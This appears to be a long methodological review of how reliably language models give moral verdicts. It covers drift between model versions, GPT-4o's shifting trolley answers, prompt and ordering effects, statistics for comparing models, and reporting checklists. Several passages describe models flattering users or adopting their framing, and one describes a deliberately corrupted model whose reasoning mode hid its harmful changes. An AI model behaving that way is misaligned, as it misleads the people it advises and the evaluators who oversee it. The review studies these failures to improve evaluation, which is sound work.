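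Gemini Flash may have reversed its verdicts because it switched from favoring Case 1 to favoring Case 2, not because it came to value pedestrians more. The study reused Takemoto's method of generating scenarios, in which choosing Case 2 always spared the pedestrians. But a general switch of that size should also have lowered Flash's fitness score by about 0.7, since Case 1 contained the fitter group three-quarters of the time, and every Gemini version scored about −0.3 on fitness. If position bias explains the reversal, it must have operated mainly in dilemmas about passengers and pedestrians. Either way, someone who relied on the earlier release's verdicts would have got the opposite answer from the later one.

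Concern about updates goes back to 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the three researchers also asked the same version the same questions again, and its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one comparison and 7.0% in another. Kaplan also cites a 2026 study in which Naser traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. Kaplan objects that none of the studies in this line of work gives the smallest change it could have detected.

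### Is there a trend from one generation to the next?

The evidence that newer models are steadily more consistent is poor, so much of the older evidence about unstable verdicts may still apply.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three generations of each of four open model families: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They used 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, social bias and safety, so the results concern questions with a set answer, not moral disputes. Scores moved up or down by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2.2 points expected from sampling error alone.

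Scores fell in 19 of the 40 comparisons. Qwen2.5 did worse than Qwen2 on all five tests, and its truthfulness score dropped from 51.3% to 24.7%. The test procedure could explain some of these drops. One of the three prompts asked for reasoning before the answer, but the software cut the reply off after 64 tokens and took the last option letter as the answer. A newer model that gave longer explanations might have been cut off before it reached its answer. Fan and colleagues make no claim about causes, but they conclude that one release's score should not be carried over to the next.

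There is better evidence that newer models are more decided. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured how likely models were to choose a rule-breaking action in each of many scenarios. Llama 2 7B's probabilities were often between 25% and 75%, while those of Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.1 were mostly near 0% or 100%. Within the Llama and Qwen families, newer versions tended to be more decided, and so did larger ones.

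That should reduce random variation, but the verdict still depends on the question's form. When Huang tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, it consistently answered "no" rather than consistently favoring one verdict.

Newer models may be easier to influence in one respect. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) compared two generations of models on moral dilemmas after telling them about a view that differed from their own. The models moved toward views fairly close to theirs and largely ignored more distant ones, and the newer generation generally accepted a wider range. The researchers also reworded the scenarios in two ways, and a model's most common answer on a rating scale stayed the same across all three wordings in only 50% to 75% of dilemmas. Each model's ranking of the dilemmas hardly changed, so many of the shifts were probably small.

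Parikh's *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) examines how a model's reply changes when the user adds a tag such as "right?" to a question. An earlier version covered 45 models, and its title referred to a "generational reversal" of sycophancy. The current version covers 106 models, and its title no longer includes the phrase. It would be unwise to cite the paper as evidence of a simple generational trend, although the title change is not a retraction. The paper also tests tag questions, which differ from moral verdicts. In the yes-or-no experiments, the bias of Huang's models did not consistently rise or fall with release date or size.

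### What "mostly stable" refers to

A 2026 conference paper by Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, seems to suggest otherwise. It reports "mostly stable moral profiles" within and across six chatbots: GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V3.

The researchers asked each chatbot to rate 90 short descriptions of wrongdoing from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong". They repeated the whole set five times within five hours, in a different order each time. The result therefore concerns repetition on a single day and cannot conflict with evidence that models change between versions or over several weeks.

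The paper gives two measures of consistency that can look contradictory. For GPT-4, Cronbach's alpha was 0.94 and the intraclass correlation was 0.77, where 1 would mean perfect consistency in both cases. The intraclass correlation (ICC) describes a single round of ratings, while alpha describes the average of all five. A standard formula links them:

alpha = 5 × ICC / (1 + 4 × ICC)

Putting GPT-4's single-round consistency of 0.767 into the formula gives 0.943, the published figure for its average ratings. Someone who asks GPT-4 once gets a rating with the lower consistency. Gemini's consistency was 0.84 for the average and 0.51 for a single round. For disloyal acts, its single-round consistency was only 0.05, so those ratings contained almost no repeatable information about which acts it rated worse.

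Like steady verdict totals, a steady profile can also hide changes in the individual ratings.

### GPT-4o's trolley answers nine days apart

The most troubling result on changes under one name appeared by accident. Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the original trolley prompt 1,000 times on March 5, 2026. On March 14 he sent the same prompt another 100 times as the baseline for his prompt variants. The API confirmed the same snapshot on both dates, and Pfeffer and colleagues had used that snapshot in their original study too:

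| When | Requests | Yes | Refusals | Yes, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | 1,000 | 41.5% | 1.7% | 42% |
| March 5, 2026 | 1,000 | 30.3% | 13.7% | 35% |
| March 14, 2026 | 100 | 14% | 21% | 18% |

Could the drop in March be luck? If nothing had changed, the best estimate of the yes rate would come from pooling the two samples, which gives 317 out of 1,100, or 28.8%. The standard error of the difference between the samples would then be

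√(0.288 × 0.712 × (1/1000 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.048

The actual difference is 0.163, or 3.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, less than once in a thousand tries. The earlier drop from 41.5% to 30.3% is larger in standard errors, at 5.2, because both samples had 1,000 requests.

This calculation treats every reply as an independent draw, but replies collected in one session might share a server or setting that another session's replies do not. The yes rate could then vary between sessions without any lasting change to the model. Himmelreich found steady rates within each session, but two dates in March are too few to tell a permanent shift from regular fluctuation. Either would change the answer for a researcher trying to reproduce a result.

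Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed its safety filters or another part of the system that delivers the model's replies. Refusals rose from 13.7% to 21%, a barely statistically significant increase. The share of yes answers also halved among replies that were not refusals, so whatever changed must have affected GPT-4o's answers and not just blocked more requests.

The footbridge results from the same two dates show no clear change. GPT-4o-mini's yes rate went from 7.7% to 7%, and o3's went from 10.2% to 5%, a drop that could be due to chance. GPT-4o almost never said yes on either date. This fits other experiments, where verdicts change most easily when a model's answers are split. A researcher who monitored a model for months using only clear-cut dilemmas could therefore miss a change that affects hard ones.

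Small samples miss changes too. If about 30% of a model's answers are yes, 100 requests per date can reliably distinguish only changes of about 13 percentage points or more from chance. With 1,000 requests per date, the threshold falls to about 4 points.

### Repeating Huang's prompts weeks later

Other models have held up better over similar periods. The supplement to *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), which reports the experiments with approve-or-oppose questions, compares answers to identical prompts collected on different dates. All three models had reasoning off:

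| Model | Time between runs | Pairs of answers | Same answer | Change in average stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 weeks | 2,981 | 97.5% | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 weeks | 5,440 | 98.8% | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 to 14 days | 5,251 | 85.6% | +0.001 |

The averages barely moved on the stance scale, which runs from −1 to +1. The two Claude models also gave nearly the same individual answers, though probably in part because both usually answered "no". Two models that each answer "no" 95% of the time, regardless of the question, would agree on 90.5% of prompts by chance (0.95² + 0.05²).

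Luna's higher flip rate of 14.4% isn't evidence that OpenAI changed the model. Huang ran everything at temperature 1, so answers can vary between runs of the same model. If Luna gave its less common answer to each prompt 8% of the time, two runs on the same afternoon would disagree about as often (2 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 14.7%). Steady drift should also make answers disagree more as the time between them grows. Luna's answers matched 85.7% of the time after about two weeks and 82.5% after about three days, although the second figure comes from only 126 pairs. Repeating the prompts on the same day would settle the question by measuring how much random disagreement to subtract from the flip rate.

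Huang did find a change in another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a case study in the supplement, the model's behavior shifted over seven weeks while its name stayed the same. Huang re-collected the answers through the same route and used the model's preference for the first option to try to separate the effect of time from other differences. This analysis used 11 matched groups, and Huang presents it as a description, not a test of what caused the shift.

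### An alias that reversed

GPT-4o's trolley answers changed under a dated snapshot. With an alias, a change should surprise nobody, but it can still ruin a comparison.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They had another model, Kimi K2, play the user in 20-turn conversations, and graded each reply for behaviors such as flattery, treating a delusion as true, and suggesting outside help. They tested ChatGPT-5 under the name gpt-5-chat-latest, which OpenAI provides so developers can test the model behind its chat website. They report that two tests under that name, two months apart, produced opposite patterns of behavior.

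An OpenAI update between the tests is the obvious explanation, since such an alias is meant to track updates. A reversal is evidence of a model change only if the rest of the test stayed the same, including the people who ran it. Long conversations also vary because Kimi K2 does not write the same messages every time. Each condition had only 14 conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52 for the overall scores). These factors don't make a complete reversal likely by chance, but they make the size of the change hard to judge. The study also measures conduct over a whole conversation, so it is weak evidence of how often a one-word verdict would flip.

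### What can change behind a name

Some model names don't identify an exact version. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), a study of how models rate people's motives, lists a model as "DeepSeek V3" and gives its API name as deepseek-chat. That API name doesn't show whether the study used V3, V3.1 or V3.2, which Takemoto tested as separate versions.

Even a snapshot covers only the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produced. A good deal of other software runs between the weights and the user. Filters may screen requests or replies. The provider may also run the model at lower numerical precision to save money, which slightly alters the probability of each word and can change a close verdict.

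OpenAI's API offers a partial check by returning a code with each reply, called the *system fingerprint*, which identifies the configuration that produced it. The fingerprint can change even when the weights and the model's name stay the same. Himmelreich did not save the fingerprints and now recommends that others do. If they had differed between March 5 and March 14, a configuration change would have been the leading explanation for the difference in answers. The fingerprints could not have confirmed it, because they do not show what changed or whether the change affected the answers.

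The researcher's own software can also add material to a prompt. Huang intercepted the requests that two command-line programs sent when given a dilemma of 1,295 characters. Even at its minimum setting, Anthropic's program added about 500 characters of instructions and information about the computer. OpenAI's added roughly 1,072 tokens of descriptions of four software tools. An update to such a program could change the prompt even if the researcher typed the same text. Huang avoided this problem in the main experiments by sending requests without tools.

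Reasoning settings cause a different problem, because they don't always carry over from one version to the next. In October 2026, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with reasoning off, but used the low-effort setting for Opus 5.5, where reasoning could not be switched off. Huang had tested the earlier Opus 5 with reasoning off, so comparing the two Opus results would measure the combined effect of the update and the change in reasoning setting.

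Reasoning can also hide a change in the model. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and tested whether the model became more self-interested or more willing to help with harmful requests. With reasoning on, its answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan tested one small model, altered on purpose, and the questions were not moral disputes. Still, the result gives researchers a reason to compare versions with reasoning on and off where the provider allows it.

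Long collection periods make all of these problems harder to detect. The experiments in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) ran from January 26 to April 18, 2026, which includes both of Himmelreich's dates in March. If a researcher runs one prompt in February and the next in April, a model change in between can look like a difference between the prompts. Running the prompts in random order would spread the effect of the change evenly across them. Himmelreich's main comparisons avoid this problem because he ran his prompt variants together on March 14.

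### What remains after a model is withdrawn

OpenAI has retired o1-mini, the reasoning model behind the claim that a smarter ChatGPT is more utilitarian. Readers can still recalculate the percentages that Pfeffer and colleagues published, for example by excluding refusals, but no one can now test how o1-mini would have answered a differently worded question.

That matters because wording strongly affected the answers of its successor, o3-mini. Himmelreich found that the model recommended the push far more often when the prompt described the footbridge case. The yes rate of o1-mini might have risen as steeply, or hardly at all, and there is no longer any way to check.

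Testing a successor model is also a poor substitute for repeating an experiment on the original model. On the original footbridge prompt, o3-mini refused far more often than o1-mini had and seldom said yes. If Himmelreich had found such a gap when repeating the experiment on o1-mini, it would have cast serious doubt on the original result. Because o3-mini is a different model, the gap could instead reflect a difference between the two models.

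Saved replies can partly make up for losing access to a model. Before OpenAI withdrew o1-mini, bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested it on the self-driving-car dilemmas. They also published their data and code. The model almost always spared the larger group and had almost no preference between pedestrians and passengers. The scenarios were unbalanced, but a researcher could now reweight the data so that each group counts equally often as Case 1 and Case 2. This would correct the scores for age or group size without querying o1-mini again. Reweighting could not correct the score for pedestrians, because they were always in the same position, or show what o1-mini would have done with "(A)" and "(B)" as labels.

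This is a good argument for publishing every reply along with the scenario that produced it, because averages alone would not allow the correction. Fan and colleagues kept only totals for each test, so nobody can tell from their records which answers changed between generations.

Models with downloadable weights are much safer from retirement. Fan and colleagues ran the first three releases of Mistral 7B for their 2026 paper, years after the oldest came out, and recorded the exact files they used. Anyone with the files and a suitable computer should be able to rerun the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models in the other studies too. Other parts of the procedure can still change, so studies also need to record the software version and numerical precision.

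For commercial models, published run dates show how long some of them stayed in service:

| Model | Latest documented run | Study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 snapshot | June 21–24, 2026 | *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 21–24, 2026 | *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* |
| o3 and o3-mini | March 2026 | Himmelreich |

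According to these dates, the GPT-4o snapshot outlasted o1-mini by long enough that somebody could have repeated the trolley prompt on it more than three months after the unexplained drop. A third measurement of the yes rate, with fingerprints recorded, would have cost little and helped to show whether the drop lasted. The dates do not guarantee that the models are still available in December 2026.

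A company can make a study impossible to repeat without retiring any models. *Do large language models rank moral values?* relies on the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. The researchers had to leave Claude out because Anthropic's API doesn't provide these probabilities, and they had to run the other models without reasoning. If a company stopped providing the probabilities or letting users turn reasoning off, the study could no longer be repeated on that company's models.

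### How recent the tested models are

The newest models in this research are Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which were tested on October 20 and 21, 2026, in the study of motives. They answered survey questions in the role of various people, so the results do not show how stable the models' own verdicts are.

The experiments on wording and answer format tested slightly older models. Huang's experiments included Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash, and Isley and colleagues retold Reddit disputes to GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The most detailed work on Reddit verdicts, with 11 edits and four protocols, used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. Nobody has repeated that whole design on a 2026 model, so its flip rates describe models that most users no longer use.

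## Comparing models when the prompt changes the score

Changing the prompt can alter every model's score without changing how the models rank. If new instructions make every model blame the narrator 10 percentage points more often, the strictest model remains so. The ranking changes only if the instructions affect some models more than others.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found such a case with factual questions. They measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. When they moved the instruction about answer format from the objection to the original question, Qwen2.5-3B gave up correct answers 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often, on the same 36 questions. The wording of the instruction also changed slightly, so its position may not explain the whole difference. But the result of comparing the two models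 with only one of these templates would still depend on which template was used.

### The parts of a score

A simple formula separates harmless prompt effects from harmful ones:

score = model + prompt + model-by-prompt + noise

The *model* term is a model's average score over all reasonable prompts. The *prompt* term is how much a prompt raises or lowers every model's score. The *model-by-prompt* term is any further effect the prompt has on a particular model. Noise covers random variation between runs and in the choice of disputes for the test.

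Subtracting one model's score from another's on the same prompt cancels the prompt term, but the model-by-prompt terms remain. Here is an invented example, in which the score is the percentage of disputes where a model agrees with Reddit and there is no noise:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Model B | 55 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| A minus B | −15 | +15 | 0 | 0 |

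Prompt 1 lowers the two models' average score by 2.5 points, which doesn't affect their order. It also lowers A's score by another 7.5 points and raises B's by 7.5. A researcher who used only prompt 1 would conclude that B is better by 15 points. Using only prompt 2 would give the opposite result, and using only prompt 3 would give a tie.

How many prompts would settle the matter? The three differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, so the average difference over P prompts has a standard error of 15/√P. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. To get it down to five points:

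P = (1.96 × 15 / 5)² ≈ 35

Even this number is rough, because three prompts are too few to show how much scores vary between prompts in general. A standard deviation of 15 from three values is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 8 to 94. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives the same warning about estimating the effect of phrasing from three versions.

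Differences of 15 points are realistic, at least for large changes in the protocol. In the first ELEPHANT study, switching from forced verdicts to open answers changed the share of cleared narrators by between −27 and +15 points, depending on the model, with a standard deviation of about 15 points.

### Why more disputes do not help

Adding disputes to the test reduces only the noise. Suppose A and B each agree with Reddit half the time, independently of each other. The middle column below shows the usual 95% interval for the difference between them, and the last column adds the variation between prompts from the example:

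| Disputes, all with one prompt | Interval from disputes alone | Interval including the choice of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±14 | ±33 |
| 1,000 | ±4 | ±30 |
| 10,000 | ±1 | ±29 |

A researcher who tested both models on 10,000 disputes with prompt 1 would report that B leads by 15 points, give or take about one, even though the models are equally good.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt can become less reliable as comparisons are added. Messing used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply, and replaced the voters with LLM judges. With 100 comparisons, 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all the judges and prompts about as often as they should. With 2,000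 comparisons, they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result of a single setup.

Prompts don't always matter this much. Messing also tried four prompts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. In a safety test, the wording of the judges' prompt accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score. The interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%, so looking only at the average effect of each wording would have missed most of its influence. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find out which choices matter before paying for a large one.

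### Using several prompts

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) first argued for testing models on many prompts in *State of What Art?*. They used GPT-3.5 to write roughly 200 paraphrases of the instructions for each of 25 language tasks, checked them by hand, and ran up to 16 open models on them. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. On another task, T0pp ranked first among 11 models under one paraphrase and ninth under another.

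In 15 of the 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found two paraphrases that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. Some reversals would occur by luck among models of similar ability, because 200 paraphrases give almost 20,000 pairs to choose from and each paraphrase had only 100 test questions. The shifts for individual models are better evidence that wording matters, although all of these models are now old and small.

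Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that someone developing a general model should look at its average score over many prompts, while someone building a product can find the best prompt for each model and compare those scores. In the invented example, A and B tie on average, but A scores higher when each model gets its best prompt (60 to 55), and B scores higher when each gets its worst (45 to 40).

Choosing the best prompt makes sense only when there is a right answer. In a moral dispute, the "best" prompt is the one that produces the verdicts the researcher hoped for, so averaging scores across prompts is safer. The average should include only prompts that ask the same question, so "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?" need separate scores.

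Using all 35 prompts on every dispute would take 35 times as many requests as using one. A researcher with 1,000 disputes can instead divide them at random among the prompts, about 29 per prompt, and give every model the same pairings. This takes no more requests than using one prompt throughout and, with the numbers above, would reduce the interval from ±30 points to about ±7. However, each dispute appears under only one prompt, so the data can't be used to measure how often changing the prompt flips an individual verdict.

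The test material can matter even more than the prompt. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) calculated how certain each model's rank was among 15 models on MMLU. They tested every pair of models and counted how many models each one clearly beat or clearly lost to. For example, if a model clearly loses to three others and clearly beats five, its true rank is anywhere from 4th to 10th.

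The model ranking was almost completely settled when the 100 prompts in the data were treated as a sample of possible prompts, but much less certain when the 57 subjects were treated as a sample of possible subjects. In the second case, three different models could have been fourth. The stable ranking came from averaging 100 prompts, so it doesn't justify using only one. The results suggest that a benchmark needs several kinds of dispute as well as several prompts.

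### Order, repeats and error bars

Presenting the options in both orders doubles the number of requests, and swapping the labels as well quadruples it. Randomizing the order and labels for each dispute adds no requests. As in the self-driving-car dilemmas, either method corrects the averages but not the individual verdicts.

Repeated runs of the same prompt measure randomness, which a researcher could otherwise easily mistake for an effect of the prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates the difficulty of questions from the effects of prompts and of repeated runs, and treats its figure for prompt effects as an upper limit because that figure may include randomness. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs because a single run can't show how much results vary by chance. But repeating one prompt doesn't measure the effect of changing its wording.

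Repeating questions also helps less with each repeat. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test. Messing compared ways of spending a fixed budget on MMLU and found that asking everything three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as adding more questions and then more prompts.

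Miller advises against lowering the temperature to avoid repeated sampling, partly because it can hide how much a model's verdicts vary. For example, a model that changes its verdict after an objection in 20% of its replies may appear never to do so at temperature 0. Gupta and colleagues sampled 20 replies per question for a similar reason.

Comparing two models dispute by dispute is free and often makes the result more precise. If two scores have standard errors SE_A and SE_B, and the models' results on individual disputes have a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference is

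√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

When both models' scores have a standard error of 2 points, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points if the correlation r between the scores is 0, and 2.0 points if r is 0.5. Models usually do well on some of the same cases, so r is usually positive. The calculation must also treat all versions of one story as a group, because 11 rewrites of a Reddit post are not independent disputes. In one reading test, Miller found that ignoring such groups made the standard error a third of its correct size.

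With more than two models, some differences will look real by chance. Eleven models form 55 pairs, so if the models were all equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce nearly three false differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models and recommends correcting for the number of comparisons.

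Kaplan suggests checking the whole procedure by comparing a model with itself. Two independent samples from one unchanged model should show no difference, so any gap between them shows roughly how large a gap the method produces by chance. A benchmark could do this by entering one model twice under different names. The two entries should use different random selections of prompts, because identical prompts would leave out the variation in wording.

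Letting models answer freely keeps answer words and labels from swaying their verdicts, but a judge model must then classify each reply, and people must check a sample of its decisions. The choice of judge can have a large effect. In Messing's safety test, differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cut the error by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of the single-prompt, single-judge version.

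### Sixty answers per dilemma

Sauter and Schirmer combined several of these precautions in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. Each of their dilemmas offers two actions, one of which breaks a moral rule (for example, killing a gang leader to save hostages). They put each dilemma to a model 60 times, ten times for each combination of three question forms and two action orders. Every request started a new session at temperature 1, with reasoning switched off in models that had it. They used text-matching rules to identify the choice in each reply, and a second model to classify the replies that the rules couldn't.

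For each of the three forms of the question, Sauter and Schirmer estimated the probability that the model would choose the rule-breaking action. They averaged these estimates and calculated 95% intervals by repeatedly resampling the results. They also published the dates they used each model and the share of replies that were refusals or unreadable. That share was below 5% for most models but much higher for Llama 2 7B.

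This is a good protocol to copy, with two changes. The first is to publish the results for each question form and order as well as the average. An average of 0.5 might come from an undecided model, or from one that always picks the first action and so chooses the rule-breaking one in half the requests. It might also come from a model that never gives a valid reply, because Sauter and Schirmer entered 0.5 whenever a question form produced none.

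The second change is to use more wordings and fewer repeats. Fifteen wordings, two orders and two repeats still make 60 requests. If wording mattered as much as in the invented example, the standard error it adds to a comparison of two models would fall from 8.7 points to 3.9. Avoiding extra requests matters because the full design, with 302 dilemmas and 585 variations on them, already takes about 53,000 requests per model.

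### What a paper has to report

Another researcher can reproduce a result, or work out why it fails to reproduce, only if the paper and its data include:

- the full text of every request, including the system message, the order of the options and their labels;
- the exact model name, the dates of the requests, and the system fingerprint if the provider supplies one;
- the temperature, the limit on reply length, the reasoning setting, and how much reasoning the model actually did;
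- the number of repeats and each model's noise floor;
- every reply, together with the story and prompt that produced it;
- the rule for reading verdicts, with the shares of refusals and unreadable replies for each model and prompt;
- the judge model, its instructions, and how well it agrees with people on difficult replies;
- what the error bars cover (disputes, repeated runs, prompts or judges);
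- every prompt the researchers tried, including those they abandoned.

The first item guards against an error that is otherwise very hard to notice. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found that one of their formatting changes had never reached the model on two benchmarks because the program that built the final prompts ignored it. Had they missed this, the results would have looked perfectly stable.

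Trying many setups and publishing the best one inflates the score. Meta privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch. Messing estimates that choosing the best of 27 would add about 56 points to a model's rating if the results came from one judge and one prompt, and 32 points if the benchmark averaged over five prompts and three judges.

### How much comes from rigid scoring?

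Hua and colleagues blame rigid scoring for much of the instability in earlier research. Such scoring can itself create a model-by-prompt effect, because models differ in how well they follow each answer format.

The researchers ranked four open models on a set of science questions under 12 prompts and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation. Agreement averaged 0.30 when the software compared the probabilities of the listed options and 0.92 when a judge model read the written answers.

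Messing excluded a fifth MMLU prompt from his main analysis. It left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before reaching an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the software could read only 44% of the answers and marked the rest wrong.

Better scoring only partly solves the problem. On GPQA Diamond, a set of much harder science questions, the judge model raised the agreement between Hua and colleagues' rankings of the same four models only from 0.15 to 0.50. Adding three commercial models raised it to 0.90, probably because they were much stronger than the open ones and stayed at the top. A ranking is easy to reproduce when the models differ widely in performance, but readers usually need a benchmark to choose between models that perform similarly.

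The objection also explains only some of the instability in moral verdicts. It accounts for the missing verdicts that gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an undeservedly good sycophancy score on ELEPHANT, but not for GPT-4o-mini's reversal on the footbridge case, where the replies were readable.

### People respond to wording too

Human answers also depend on the question's framing, so it would be unfair to demand perfect consistency from a model. Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people on 20 of their dilemmas. Participants chose the rule-breaking action 12.2 percentage points more often when it would help someone close to them instead of a stranger, and 8.3 points more often when the story spelled out the action's benefits. Most of the models' shifts were between 5 and 15 points.

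Changing a stranger to a relative changes more than the wording, since many people think they owe more to their families. But a third version changed almost nothing but the presentation, adding only vivid suffering, such as terrified screams in the hostage story, and people still chose the rule-breaking action 10.5 points more often.

People seem less prone to the cruder effects, such as favoring an option because of its position. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked about 600 people to choose the better of two answers several times, and excluded only two people for always picking the answer in the same position. By contrast, one model in the self-driving-car experiments chose the second case 99% of the time.

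People are inconsistent too, which is a good reason to give them the same set of prompts as the models and use their flip rate as a baseline. But their inconsistency doesn't justify ranking models on one prompt, because two groups of people would be just as hard to rank if each had answered only one version of a questionnaire.

### When one prompt is enough

A company that will always use one prompt in its product should test models with that prompt. In the invented example, if the product uses prompt 1, model B is the better choice by 15 points, however well A does with prompt 2. The company still needs to test with varied stories, because users will write their own, and to repeat the test whenever it changes the prompt or the model.

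A single published prompt also prevents developers from quietly choosing wording that favors their own model. But most claims based on moral benchmarks are about models in general, and a ranking from one forced-choice prompt can't support those claims.

### Consistent but no better

Developers could try to reduce unstable verdicts by training models to be more consistent. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) shows that consistency can improve while other aspects of moral judgment stay the same or get worse.

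They trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma at a time, judged them against each other in pairs, and learned to write more like the winners. It judged each pair in both orders, and the result was a tie if the preferred argument changed. The reward was therefore for good arguments rather than stable verdicts, but the verdicts became more stable anyway:

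| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that flip when the options change places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| ELEPHANT disputes in which both narrators are cleared | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Replies that accept the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Correct morals chosen for fables | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model was firmer about its verdicts but no less influenced by the narrator. It scored its own replies for framing, which is a weak method, but the framing score also rose, by 4.3 points, when a larger model scored the same replies. The trained model also became less consistent at judging other arguments. Its preference between two arguments changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from about 30%.

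De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also put four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt. Well-chosen examples reduced its flip rate to 2.1% and the share of disputes in which it cleared both narrators to 26.8%, but it then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of replies. Even arbitrary examples reduced the flip rate to 4.3%. A low flip rate is evidently easy to achieve, so a developer who advertises one has shown little about how well the model judges disputes.

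The experiment shows that a benchmark that rewards only consistency could rank the trained model higher even though its judgment had not improved. It does not establish that greater consistency makes a model easier to lead, because it tested only one small model and the changes after training were modest.

### Is the verdict the right thing to measure?

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, think that research on moral competence pays too much attention to verdicts of any kind. They surveyed 69 papers that tested LLMs' moral competence, and all but one scored the models' verdicts. Three quarters of the papers compared the verdicts with a reference answer, such as a majority opinion. Only 10 tested whether a verdict was one that reasonable people could accept, and only 3 tested whether a model identified when it needed more information.

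Snoswell and colleagues argue that a reference answer often has no authority, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. They also argue that the writers of most test stories have already picked out the morally important facts, which is a large part of moral judgment in real life. They would rather measure the quality of a model's reasons, whether its verdicts are reasonable and consistent, and whether a user can steer it toward a different ethical outlook. A model that can be steered this way *should* change its verdict when the prompt asks it to reason as a utilitarian.

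Kilov and colleagues tried a version of this approach. They asked six models and a group of people to identify the important features of a story, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would need to know. Other people then chose the better of two answers on each task. With stories from earlier research, no model did significantly worse than the human group on any of the five tasks. With new stories that buried the important facts among irrelevant ones, several models were significantly worse than people at finding those facts, a weakness that a test with neatly supplied facts would not have shown.

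But scoring reasons does not remove the problems of scoring verdicts. In the first of those experiments, an average of 72% of the raters agreed on which answer was better, so the results still depend on who does the rating. Rewarding good arguments may also teach models to sound convincing. During training by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, Gemma used "must" and "should" much more often but showed no sign of better moral judgment on the other tests. Someone who asks whether they should apologize to a flatmate will also probably act on the verdict, however good the reasons are.

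If "nobody is at fault" and "the other person is at fault" are both reasonable verdicts on a dispute, a model that flips between them has not clearly made a mistake, but its users will still get different advice.

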